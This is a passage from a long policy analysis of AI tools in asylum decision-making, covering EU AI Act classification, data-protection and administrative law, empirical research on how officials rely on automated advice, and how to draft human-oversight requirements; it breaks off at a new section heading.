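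- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** Software may compare completed files for quality reports, without proposing outcomes in live cases.
- **A preparatory task.** Software may transcribe or translate an interview before the assessment starts. The possible effect on that assessment has to be very low.

A system needs to meet only one of the four exemptions, though the Commission wants authorities to read them all narrowly. Human involvement can count a little as evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory. Providers assess their own systems, and they must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database. A national market surveillance authority can later reject the assessment and impose a penalty.

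A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. Grouping people by age or sex alone isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting their behaviour is. Software that uses past overstay rates to produce a risk flag for a named traveller is profiling that traveller, even if the rates came from anonymous statistics.

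The Commission's asylum examples closely resemble all three test cases. Software that analyses recorded speech to suggest a region of origin is high-risk, because the examiner uses the result to decide which facts to accept. The priority score is high-risk too. A tool may sort files by public and objective criteria, but it may not choose an applicant's procedure. Predicting someone's chance of success from their personal details is profiling in any case.

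The Commission would exempt software that summarises interviews if it produces "neutral summaries for the file" without advising on next steps or suggesting outcomes. The exemption would not cover a tool that adds things the applicant did not say, assesses credibility, or links the applicant's statements to the legal rules.

This is the least convincing part of the draft. Elsewhere, the Commission describes a harmless summary as "neutral, non-prioritised", but nobody can turn 54 pages into one without deciding what matters. The draft is stricter about phones. A tool that extracts location data from an applicant's device may count as preparatory if it extracts every item without prioritising any. Labelling a document "less useful" is enough to lose the exemption for a procedural task, so it is odd that a tool can leave out the police officer's phone call and keep the exemption for a preparatory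 one. The Commission also says that helping to examine a claim includes early steps that analyse the interview. A court could well decide that a summary affects the substance of the claim if the caseworker bases her questions and searches on it.

Some of the British pilot summaries were inaccurate, and a summary that invents a fact adds something the applicant did not say. But the tool's classification depends on its intended purpose, and no provider intends its software to invent facts, so an unreliable tool might still be formally exempt. The prompt could matter more than these errors. If it has the model arrange the facts under the Convention's five reasons for persecution, the tool arguably links the applicant's statements to the law and loses the exemption. Britain is outside the Act, but an EU country with a similar tool would need to resolve this.

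Splitting a system into harmless parts doesn't avoid a high-risk classification, because the Commission assesses connected components together. If an office linked its summary tool to an assistant that flagged inconsistencies and suggested questions, the whole system would be high-risk, including the summaries.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. So the passage on summaries could still change.

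The Act also covers only AI systems, which must infer their outputs from their inputs. Software that adds up points under rules written by officials may not qualify, even if its score has the same effect on the applicant as a prediction.

### Whose mind made the decision

An older rule of administrative law bars officials from handing their statutory powers to someone else without authority. In Britain, civil servants may use most of a minister's powers in the minister's name, a principle that goes back to the *Carltona* case of 1943, so a caseworker can refuse a claim on behalf of the Home Secretary. The principle covers officials, not software. Parliament has sometimes said so in legislation when it wanted computers to take decisions, as it did for social security in 1998.

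The other rule forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means following a policy so rigidly that they no longer consider the individual case. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a ministry refused grants for any item costing less than £25, and a company that had spent millions on gas cylinders below that price objected. The House of Lords accepted the policy because the ministry was still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A manager who told caseworkers to refuse every applicant whom the dialect software contradicts would prevent them from considering anything new an applicant had to say.

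A person who meets the Convention's definition of a refugee is entitled to protection, so recognising a refugee is not strictly a matter of discretion. A lawyer in an asylum case would therefore more often complain that the caseworker had failed in the duty, set out in *Karanakaran*, to weigh all the evidence. The same facts can support both this complaint and one about discretion.

An Australian tax dispute raised the more basic question of whether a decision exists if no human has thought about the matter. *'It is a bad look'*, an article in the E-Journal of Tax Research, reports that the Australian Taxation Office billed a Mr Pintarich for about A$1.1 million, including about A$300,000 in interest. In December 2014, it sent him a computer-generated letter which appeared to say that paying about A$839,000 would settle the debt. The letter carried the Deputy Commissioner's name but no signature.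 Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* adds that an officer had produced it from a "template bulk issue letter" and could not change the text or the interest calculation. In May 2016, the office decided that Mr Pintarich still owed interest. He argued that the letter had already excused him from paying it.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and to express that conclusion outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had considered whether to cancel the interest, so the office had made no decision in 2014 and was free to make one in 2016. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought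 the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, now that public bodies make some decisions without any human thought.

The ruling stands because Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision" in the Australian statute on judicial review. Courts review decisions, so if an automated refusal isn't a decision, the person refused may have nothing to challenge.

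In asylum, the Pintarich test could hurt or help an applicant. If software sent out a letter granting protection, the office could later say that nobody had decided anything. An applicant who received a refusal from software could make the same argument and insist that an official now consider the claim. The test has no force in Britain or the EU. It would also rarely make a difference when the software only produces a summary or a dialect report, because a caseworker who spends five minutes with a misleading summary and then refuses the claim has still gone through a mental process.

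### Three tools, four tests

| Test | Interview summary | Dialect report | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Probably not a decision, because it contains no result to follow | A decision if a mismatch leads to refusal in almost all cases | A decision if the choice of procedure affects the applicant significantly |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | The caseworker's own refusal is the decision; it is unclear whether reading only the summary counts as meaningful involvement | Human involvement is meaningful if she knows the tool's limits, considers the other evidence and can reject the report | No meaningful involvement if claims move automatically; the safeguards apply if the effect is significant |
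| EU AI Act, on the draft guidelines | Exempt as a preparatory task if it is neutral | High-risk | High-risk, and profiling rules out any exemption |
| Administrative law | A mental process exists, but the refusal is open to challenge if she misses material evidence | A mental process exists, but a rule that a mismatch always means refusal would be unlawful | Under Pintarich, there may be no decision to challenge |

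For the dialect report, the two data protection tests can give opposite results. A caseworker might listen to the recording, know the software's error rate, read the whole file and record her reasons, yet still refuse 19 of every 20 applicants whom the software contradicts. She would meet the ICO's criteria in every case, because they concern how she handles each one. Under SCHUFA, however, the report may itself be the decision, because refusal follows it almost every time across many cases.

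In this example, the pattern should worry an inspector despite the reassuring record. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 Syrian claims, about four in five of the applicants whom the software contradicted were telling the truth. An office that refused 95% of the applicants the software contradicted would mostly refuse honest people, however carefully its caseworkers had documented their reviews.

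The tests attach different consequences to a priority score produced without human involvement. Data protection law gives the applicant extra rights because no human is involved, whereas in Pintarich the lack of a human meant that there was no decision for Mr Pintarich to rely on. If a fixed points table replaced the prediction, the table might not be an AI system under the Act, and the ICO might regard it as a human rule that software merely applies. But the more rigidly the office followed the table, the stronger the complaint about fettering would become.

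The summary does best on three of the four tests, although in the bus driver's case it contributed more than anything else to a wrong refusal. Legislators and judges were thinking of outputs that resemble an answer, such as a score, a flag or a recommendation. The duty to consider all the evidence does cover omissions, and lawyers advising Open Rights Group rely on it to argue that the British tools may be unlawful. But the duty helps only in individual cases, and only after somebody has compared the summary with page 41.

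The tests also require different evidence. A provider classifies its tool under the AI Act from documents, before any caseworker has used it. An authority can therefore truthfully say that its summary tool is not high-risk even if its staff have stopped reading transcripts. To check whether staff still read them, an inspector needs records of how long caseworkers keep the transcript open and what their managers tell them to do when they are behind. For the dialect report, the inspector needs the refusal rate among applicants whom the software contradicts and, if the office has measured it, the rate among similar applicants whose caseworkers never saw a report.

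## How officials use automated advice in practice

Researchers have studied how officials use automated advice in job centres, on a child welfare hotline, in courts and in simulated tasks. They look for over-reliance (following the tool when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). The same official can do both. Selective adherence means following advice when it matches what the official already believed and discounting it otherwise.

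Field data show how people behave when their decisions have consequences, but researchers seldom know which of the tool's outputs were wrong. Researchers do know this in experiments, because they control the outputs, but the participants aren't deciding anything about a real person. The studies described here involved job centre clerks, hotline staff, judges, police officers, recruiters, bankers and members of the public. None of these people was an asylum caseworker or worked from a summary written by a language model. The results can still inform a judgment about asylum tools if the tasks are similar in relevant ways.

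### Polish clerks and a tool they disliked

The Polish job centres had the lowest override rate. Early statistics suggest that clerks changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to *Poland* by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. In another published count, the rate was below 4%.

The tool scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from the person's registration record, and the clerk entered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. A question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. The software added up the points and proposed one of the three categories. The clerk could accept or change the category, but had to give a reason only if she changed it.

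The clerks agreed with the tool without necessarily thinking well of it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff were short of time and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. A clerk may therefore accept a category she knows is wrong. Psychologists would not call this automation bias, because she has noticed the error, and training her to be more sceptical of computers wouldn't change much.

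The override rate also understates the clerks' influence. They entered most of the answers, and some chose answers that would produce the category they wanted. A clerk who thought a man deserved training could pick a different main obstacle from the list and accept the software's result, which the log would record as agreement. In an asylum office, a caseworker could similarly reword a question to APS until the answer supported the decision she had in mind.

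In many offices, the software's result was in effect the final decision, while in others using the same software it was one part of a wider assessment. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) used mixed methods to study the Polish tool and found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how well frontline staff can oversee such a system. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention. In an asylum office, the equivalent factors could include a target for clearing the queue, a manager's attitude to slow cases, the caseworker's training and whether the summary and the transcript fit on one screen.

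The Polish figures are good evidence that a formal power to disagree can go almost unused, but they don't show how many errors the clerks let through. A low override rate would be harmless if the tool were nearly always right. Nobody could say how often it was right, because there was no correct category to compare its results with. The labour ministry had tuned the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle category, and had done no statistical analysis to match the categories to people's needs.

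### A hotline where the scores were wrong

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers study errors in real cases. Staff on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. When the score for removal was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

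The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so staff had been seeing incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each call should have received and compared it with the one staff saw. They analysed 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those whose outcome the law or an open investigation had already determined.

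Staff used the tool, and it changed which calls they investigated. The overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many calls as it has the capacity for. Among calls whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But staff didn't always follow the software. They investigated 66% of all calls it labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated about as often as they did for calls labelled mandatory.

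The results of later visits to the families suggest that staff had noticed real danger. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the calls that had wrongly scored between 11 and 15, compared with 15% of the other calls in that range. This comparison covers only the calls that staff chose to investigate, so it can't show how many endangered children they missed.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated these calls about as often as calls with correct scores. In the highest range, they still investigated most of the calls falsely labelled mandatory. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since the caller could have described something alarming that the score did not cover. But the difference between 66% and 57% is modest, and it does not help a family that a social worker visits because of a database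 fault.

The study has other limits. The errors were not randomly assigned, and many were small. The "correct" score was only what the model would have produced with the right data, and the model itself could be wrong about a family. Even so, the study is better evidence than most experiments, because trained staff were making decisions about real children and did not know that anyone would later study how they responded to the fault.

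De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did well. Staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the information the software had misread. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and the tool gave them only a number, without explaining the data behind it. The researchers couldn't test these explanations because they had no way to vary the conditions.

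### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a risk score when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. The score estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Supporters expected the scores to cut the number of people in jail sharply and permanently. In their review of this research, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that some studies found no effect, while others found a much smaller reduction than expected. This is largely because judges varied so much in whether they followed the scores.

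Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that the gap between Black and white defendants in Kentucky bail decisions grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A recommendation to release people with low scores could therefore help white defendants more, even if the software gave identical scores to people with identical records.

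The hotline data contain no such pattern. After the tool arrived, staff investigated slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about white children, and they were as willing to follow the mandatory label in poor neighbourhoods as in richer ones. Selective overriding is therefore a risk to check for in each office, which can be done only by comparing overrides between groups of applicants.

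Officials can also correct errors more in one direction than the other. In Maryland, people made mistakes when working out recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly too low, and tended to discount one that was mistakenly too high. The hotline staff, by contrast, were better at noticing when a score understated the danger. In both places, officials' own sense of the case seems to have determined which errors they noticed. An asylum caseworker who sees mostly weak claims might question a summary that makes an applicant's account look strong and accept one that makes it look weak.

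### What experiments add

Experiments can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the case. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited members of the public online, described criminal defendants to them and asked them to predict the risk each one posed. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction still made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The algorithm's advice led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. The participants were amateurs doing an unfamiliar task, so the effects may not be the same size for professionals. But they judged their own accuracy poorly, which is a reason to be cautious when staff say that a tool has not influenced them.

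Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran the clearest test of selective adherence, in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction that a teacher would perform badly, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, those who thought it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, so the researchers found no automation bias.

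That finding shows only that participants gave an algorithm no more weight than they would have given an expert. People can follow an expert's bad advice too, so a government could not cite the finding as evidence that caseworkers check a tool's output properly.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept an unfavourable prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority that is negatively stereotyped in the Netherlands. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference, so the bias came from what participants already believed about the group. If asylum caseworkers behave the same way, a dialect report that contradicts an applicant's story will most harm applicants from nationalities the caseworker already distrusts.

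When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, however, they found no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used a discriminatory algorithm to help choose whom to investigate. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways. If the explanation is right, this alertness could fade as people forget the scandal.

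In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers using a mock system trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional intuition. Adding an explanation did not make them trust a recommendation more. Relying on intuition in this way will lead officers with good judgment to reject some bad advice, but it will also lead prejudiced officers to reject advice that might have corrected their prejudice.

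### The European experiment on hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

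The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to do two tasks. In one, participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, each participant received a small loan, which the researchers tripled, and decided how much of the money to give back to the lender. The researchers used the results to measure how good an employee or borrower each person would be.

The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system to predict these results. The "generic" system used the applicant's gender and nationality, among other details, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system ignored both characteristics and was less accurate, at 85% against about 92%. The researchers had too little data to check either figure on a separate group of people.

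Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. About a third worked without advice, a third with the fair system and a third with the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice even when it is good.

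The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. They favoured women when they worked without AI. That preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic system they favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. A small influence in the same direction on every choice can change the average result, even when people often reject the advice. A high override rate therefore does not prove that officials have avoided a tool's bias. An inspector would have to compare the results for different groups with and without the tool.

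The experiment provides less clear evidence of selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when its advice matched those preferences. But their own analysis found that personal preferences influenced choices equally with the fair system, the generic system and no system at all, so the evidence that AI advice changed how professionals acted on their preferences is weak.

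In a summary of the work, the EU Policy Lab (2025) says that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, since an explicit warning failed. It is weaker evidence about offices where a decision takes hours and can be appealed, because the professionals chose between strangers on six characteristics, for payments averaging about five euros.

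The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and they complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. Asylum caseworkers have even less chance to learn from results. If an applicant receives protection, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and an appeal may take so long that the caseworker has left before a judge finds a mistake.

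### From scores to written summaries

Nearly all of this research is about scores or recommendations. Applying it to ACS interview summaries requires some care because the caseworker has to find a different kind of mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues observe in their review that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, such as flying an aircraft or reading a medical scan, where a person could in principle check the answer. Algorithm aversion appears more in forecasting, where nobody can know the answer yet. Asylum caseworkers have to forecast what will happen to an applicant after return, but they can check today whether a summary matches the transcript. A caseworker may therefore distrust a program that predicts an applicant's chances and still rely too heavily on an automated summary of what the applicant said.

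People also become wary of an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, especially if it repeats the same one. A caseworker might find an invented detail in a summary odd, but she won't notice an omission unless she checks the transcript. If she stops checking, the summaries will seem perfect however many omissions they contain, and each one will give her less reason to start again. The bus driver's caseworker could have used ACS for a year without seeing it make a mistake.

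An asylum office has only some of the conditions that helped the hotline staff. The hotline worker had heard the caller and could quickly look up a child's history. A caseworker who inherited the file has nothing comparable, and checking the summary properly means doing the reading it was supposed to reduce. According to the review by De-Arteaga and colleagues, time pressure and complicated tasks both make over-reliance more likely, and asylum decisions often involve both.

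The hotline staff had also learned to judge calls without a score. Most British caseworkers in post when ACS began operating had learned to work from transcripts, but they are leaving quickly. If 42% of them left each year, as in the year to May 2025, and everyone was equally likely to leave, about a third would remain after two years. Their replacements would have learned the job with summaries available. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether new hotline staff would have noticed the errors as well as the experienced ones did, and the same doubt applies to new asylum caseworkers.

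The researchers' remark about explanations is directly relevant to the summaries that ACS gives caseworkers. If the hotline tool had displayed the data behind each score, staff might have spotted the zeros. But they might also have trusted this summary of a family's history and stopped opening the original records, which would have made them more likely to overlook something. The researchers were speculating about a tool that nobody built, so they did not measure this risk.

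Selective adherence would also take a different form with text. A caseworker can accept some statements in a summary and question others, and she is most likely to check the transcript when a statement surprises her. For example, a summary might wrongly report that an applicant gave two different dates for his arrest. A caseworker who already doubts him may see no reason to check, while a colleague who believes him will want to read the exact words. If the experiments with teachers and police officers are a guide, caseworkers will more often miss errors that fit their expectations.

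This is an inference from other kinds of advice, and it could be wrong, because text may prompt more careful reading than a number does, and lawyers and caseworkers are used to reading documents critically. The field studies do support the more general point that the same software can have very different effects depending on what else staff know and what their office rewards. An evaluation of ACS in a well-staffed pilot may therefore not describe its use in a unit that is behind on its targets.

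### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that such evidence undermines the whole approach of requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for it and found that they rest on the assumption that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, though most of the research suggests that people can't do so reliably.

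Green concludes that a government can answer critics of a questionable tool by promising that an official will review every result. The promise makes the tool look safe, so people stop asking whether the government should use it. If the official can't do what the rule expects, he argues, the rule can be worse than having none, because the public has accepted the tool on the basis of a protection that doesn't exist.

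The rule also changes who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complicated automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, while the technology and its makers keep their reputation. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the pilots of Air France 447, who crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left them to handle a confusing situation.

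The bus driver's caseworker could easily end up in this position. If she reads quickly and misses the phone call on page 41, she has broken the Home Office's rule that she must read all the evidence. The department can truthfully say that its procedures were sound and that she failed to follow them. She is responsible for an error that reading quickly made more likely, even though the department benefits from the time she saved.

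Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision. If it relies on human oversight as a safeguard, it should produce evidence that the oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification and evidence, and the agency should need democratic approval before it adopts the algorithm. Green doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. Before caseworkers used any ACS summaries in live claims, his proposal would have required testing whether they notice faulty ones.

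### What the critics of AI have to answer

Human reviewers do catch some errors. The hotline staff disregarded many false scores, including some that they could reject only with a supervisor's permission. Without their review, every false mandatory label would have led to an investigation, and the software alone would have decided the calls with falsely low scores. Their decisions may even have improved despite the fault. The share of investigations that ended without any services for the family fell from 63% before the tool arrived to 56% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that human review is useless.

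This reply weakens Green's general claim about human ability more than it weakens his proposal. The hotline shows that review can work when staff have independent information and the freedom to disagree, and Poland shows how little review may happen when they lack both time and their managers' support. A government can't tell from its written policy which of the two its own office resembles. It would need evidence from that office, which Green wants agencies to produce.

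A stronger reply is that asylum decisions were never consistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the American law professors Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed hundreds of thousands of US asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by immigration judges. They found large differences between officials deciding similar claims. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences between individual claims can't plausibly explain a gap that large among applicants of one nationality in a single court.

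Anyone who objects that a tool might distort a caseworker's judgment therefore has to say how the caseworker would judge claims without it. If two officials in the same building would decide the same claim differently, some influence from software could improve their decisions. A summary that always set out the applicant's reasons for fear in the same order might help a careless official notice facts they would otherwise miss. An applicant whose caseworker barely reads the transcript could be better off with ACS, even if one in ten of its summaries omits something.

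But consistency would help applicants only if the tool was also accurate. Human errors vary between officials, so one may notice a fact that another overlooks. If a model tends to drop passing remarks, it will do so in every office that uses it. This would harm applicants who mention the most dangerous part of their story only once, perhaps because they are ashamed of it or don't know that it matters. Outcomes could look more uniform while decisions for this group got worse.

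Outcomes may not become more uniform either. American judges disagreed widely about whom to release before they received risk scores, and afterwards they differed in how far they followed the scores. The caseworkers who now check the least are the most likely to rely on a summary without opening the transcript. A tool could therefore help most applicants whose caseworkers read carefully and do the most harm in offices where decisions were already poor.

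## Writing the requirement

An office can satisfy the rule that "a human makes the final decision" whether its caseworkers weigh all the evidence or just sign whatever the software suggests. An inspector could catch caseworkers who just sign only if the rule also specified which outputs it covers, who reviews them and when, what the reviewer must read, how free they are to disagree, what reasons they must give, and whether a refusal needs more than a grant. Legislators, judges and officials have dealt with each of these points somewhere, but none of the main texts deals with all of them.

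### The main texts and their dates

The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation (available on EUR-Lex) has applied since June 2026 and sets out how determining authorities must examine claims. Its articles on examination don't mention software, but they bind an authority regardless of the tools it uses.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act set the rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose and equip those people. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the application of both articles by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

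Offices with older systems have longer to comply. If a high-risk system was on the market before December 2027, these duties apply only if its design changes significantly, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives a final date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The EU's large databases, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum applicants' fingerprints, have until the end of 2030 if their AI components were in service before August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that a system qualifies for the extra time if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market by the deadline. So an asylum office could apparently buy a dialect tool in 2028 and use it until August 2030 without meeting the Act's oversight duties, provided the developer had sold the same model to someone else in 2027.

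Canada has had rules for longer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments and sorts systems into four impact levels. The provisions described here are from the 2023 version. The government amended the Directive in June 2025, mainly to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

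The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Federal agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, and must stop using any such tool that lacks them. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* lists seven safeguards, including human oversight "commensurate with the risks".

Principle 4 of the British government's guidance, the AI Playbook (2025), calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and for people to validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Each department has to decide which stages are the right ones.

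### Which outputs the rule covers

Canada's Directive has the broadest scope. It applies to any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" when an official decides something that affects a person's rights or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples including scores, recommendations, and summaries of a client's information for the officer who determines eligibility. The Directive covers a tool even if it only provides information to an officer who makes the final decision, so a Canadian office using a tool like ACS or APS would have to comply.

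The American memorandum covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect. As under the AI Act, a tool is still covered if a human reviews its output. But an agency can argue that an AI summary is only one of many documents, and OMB accepts that AI may be part of such a decision process without being a principal basis for the result. Whether a refusal rests mainly on the summary depends on whether the caseworker reads the transcript, which the agency can't know when it classifies the tool. A tool could therefore be classified as outside the rule and remain so while staff gradually came to rely on it.

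A rule that covers only "AI" also misses other software that affects what officers read. Canadian visa officers have used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense complex applications into simplified views. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes complaints by immigration lawyers that officers sometimes relied on the condensed version and sent out generic refusals. The immigration department replied that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool, isn't AI and makes no decisions. But an applicant's evidence can go unread whether or not the tool is AI. The Directive covers software that isn't AI only if a department developed or bought it after April 2020 or has significantly modified it since, so it doesn't cover the original Chinook.

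A drafter must also decide whether the requirement covers pilots. The Canadian rule covers a pilot if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration once the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, and asks agencies to let people opt out where possible. The exemption lets an agency learn about a tool before completing all the paperwork, but an applicant wrongly refused during a pilot faces the same danger on return as one wrongly refused at any other time.

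The same chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. An asylum office with a long queue could easily describe clearing it as a critical operation, so a drafter who copies this exception should state that a backlog is not grounds for a waiver.

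Finally, the software may change after the office has approved it. In Canada, a department must check compliance again when it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, but not after routine maintenance or minor retraining. An office might treat a new version of a language model, or a reworded prompt, as maintenance even if the summaries changed considerably. The rule should say that both require a new check.

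### Who reviews, and at what point

Article 4 of the Asylum Procedures Regulation allows only the determining authority to decide whether a claim is admissible and well-founded (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2016)467*). That article names an institution, but Article 34 sets requirements for the people who act for it. Staff who examine claims and take decisions must have appropriate knowledge of asylum law and relevant training, and must be able to ask experts about medical, cultural, religious, mental health, child-related or gender issues. The list is illustrative, so an office could also let staff consult someone who understands the software.

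Both these rules and the 2013 directive they replaced require competent and properly trained staff, according to a table from the University of Liège (2026). The standard is therefore older than tools like ACS, and a caseworker could meet it without knowing anything about how language models fail.

For high-risk systems, *Article 26* of the AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define support. A caseworker could reasonably argue that it includes the time to read a 54-page transcript, and her managers could reply that the same article preserves their freedom to organise their own resources. National rules can prevent this dispute by specifying how much time caseworkers get.

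The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the design must enable the overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

A system can make all this possible even if nobody does it. The provider could probably comply with this part of Article 14 by supplying a clear manual, a warning about over-reliance and a button for rejecting the output, even if caseworkers never pressed the button. A warning made no visible difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, so a stronger measure is needed alongside this part of the article.

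Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement in asylum, migration, border control and policing where it would be disproportionate. A drafter who wants to require two reviewers for asylum tools should make sure that both start from the original evidence, because two caseworkers who read the same faulty summary will probably agree.

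Canada's Directive is the most useful text on when a person must intervene. At impact levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the process must also include "specific human intervention points" before it. At levels I and II, the system may make a decision without a person's direct involvement. Training requirements also increase with the level. Level II requires only documentation about the system, level III adds courses, and level IV requires recurring courses and a means of verifying that staff have completed them.

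A wrongful return to persecution fits level IV, which covers decisions whose effects are likely to be irreversible. But the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that a system's level comes from a questionnaire about the whole project. Many of the questions have fixed answers with weighted scores. Das and colleagues note that one topic is whether the system includes human oversight, so promising oversight may affect the level that determines whether oversight is compulsory. An asylum rule can avoid this circularity by assigning the highest level to every tool that contributes to a decision on a claim.

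The intervention points matter because a review at the end may come too late. The 16-year-old girl in the earlier example went to an adult unit because of a facial age estimate, before anyone had interviewed her. Under the EU Regulation, staff who prepare a decision on a child's claim must have training in the rights and special needs of children. A child whom the office wrongly treats as an adult never reaches those staff, and the caseworker who makes the final decision has no reason to notice that those staff were not involved. The rule should therefore require an official to confirm the girl's age before the office allocates her claim, and a caseworker to decide the claim.

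### What the reviewer must read

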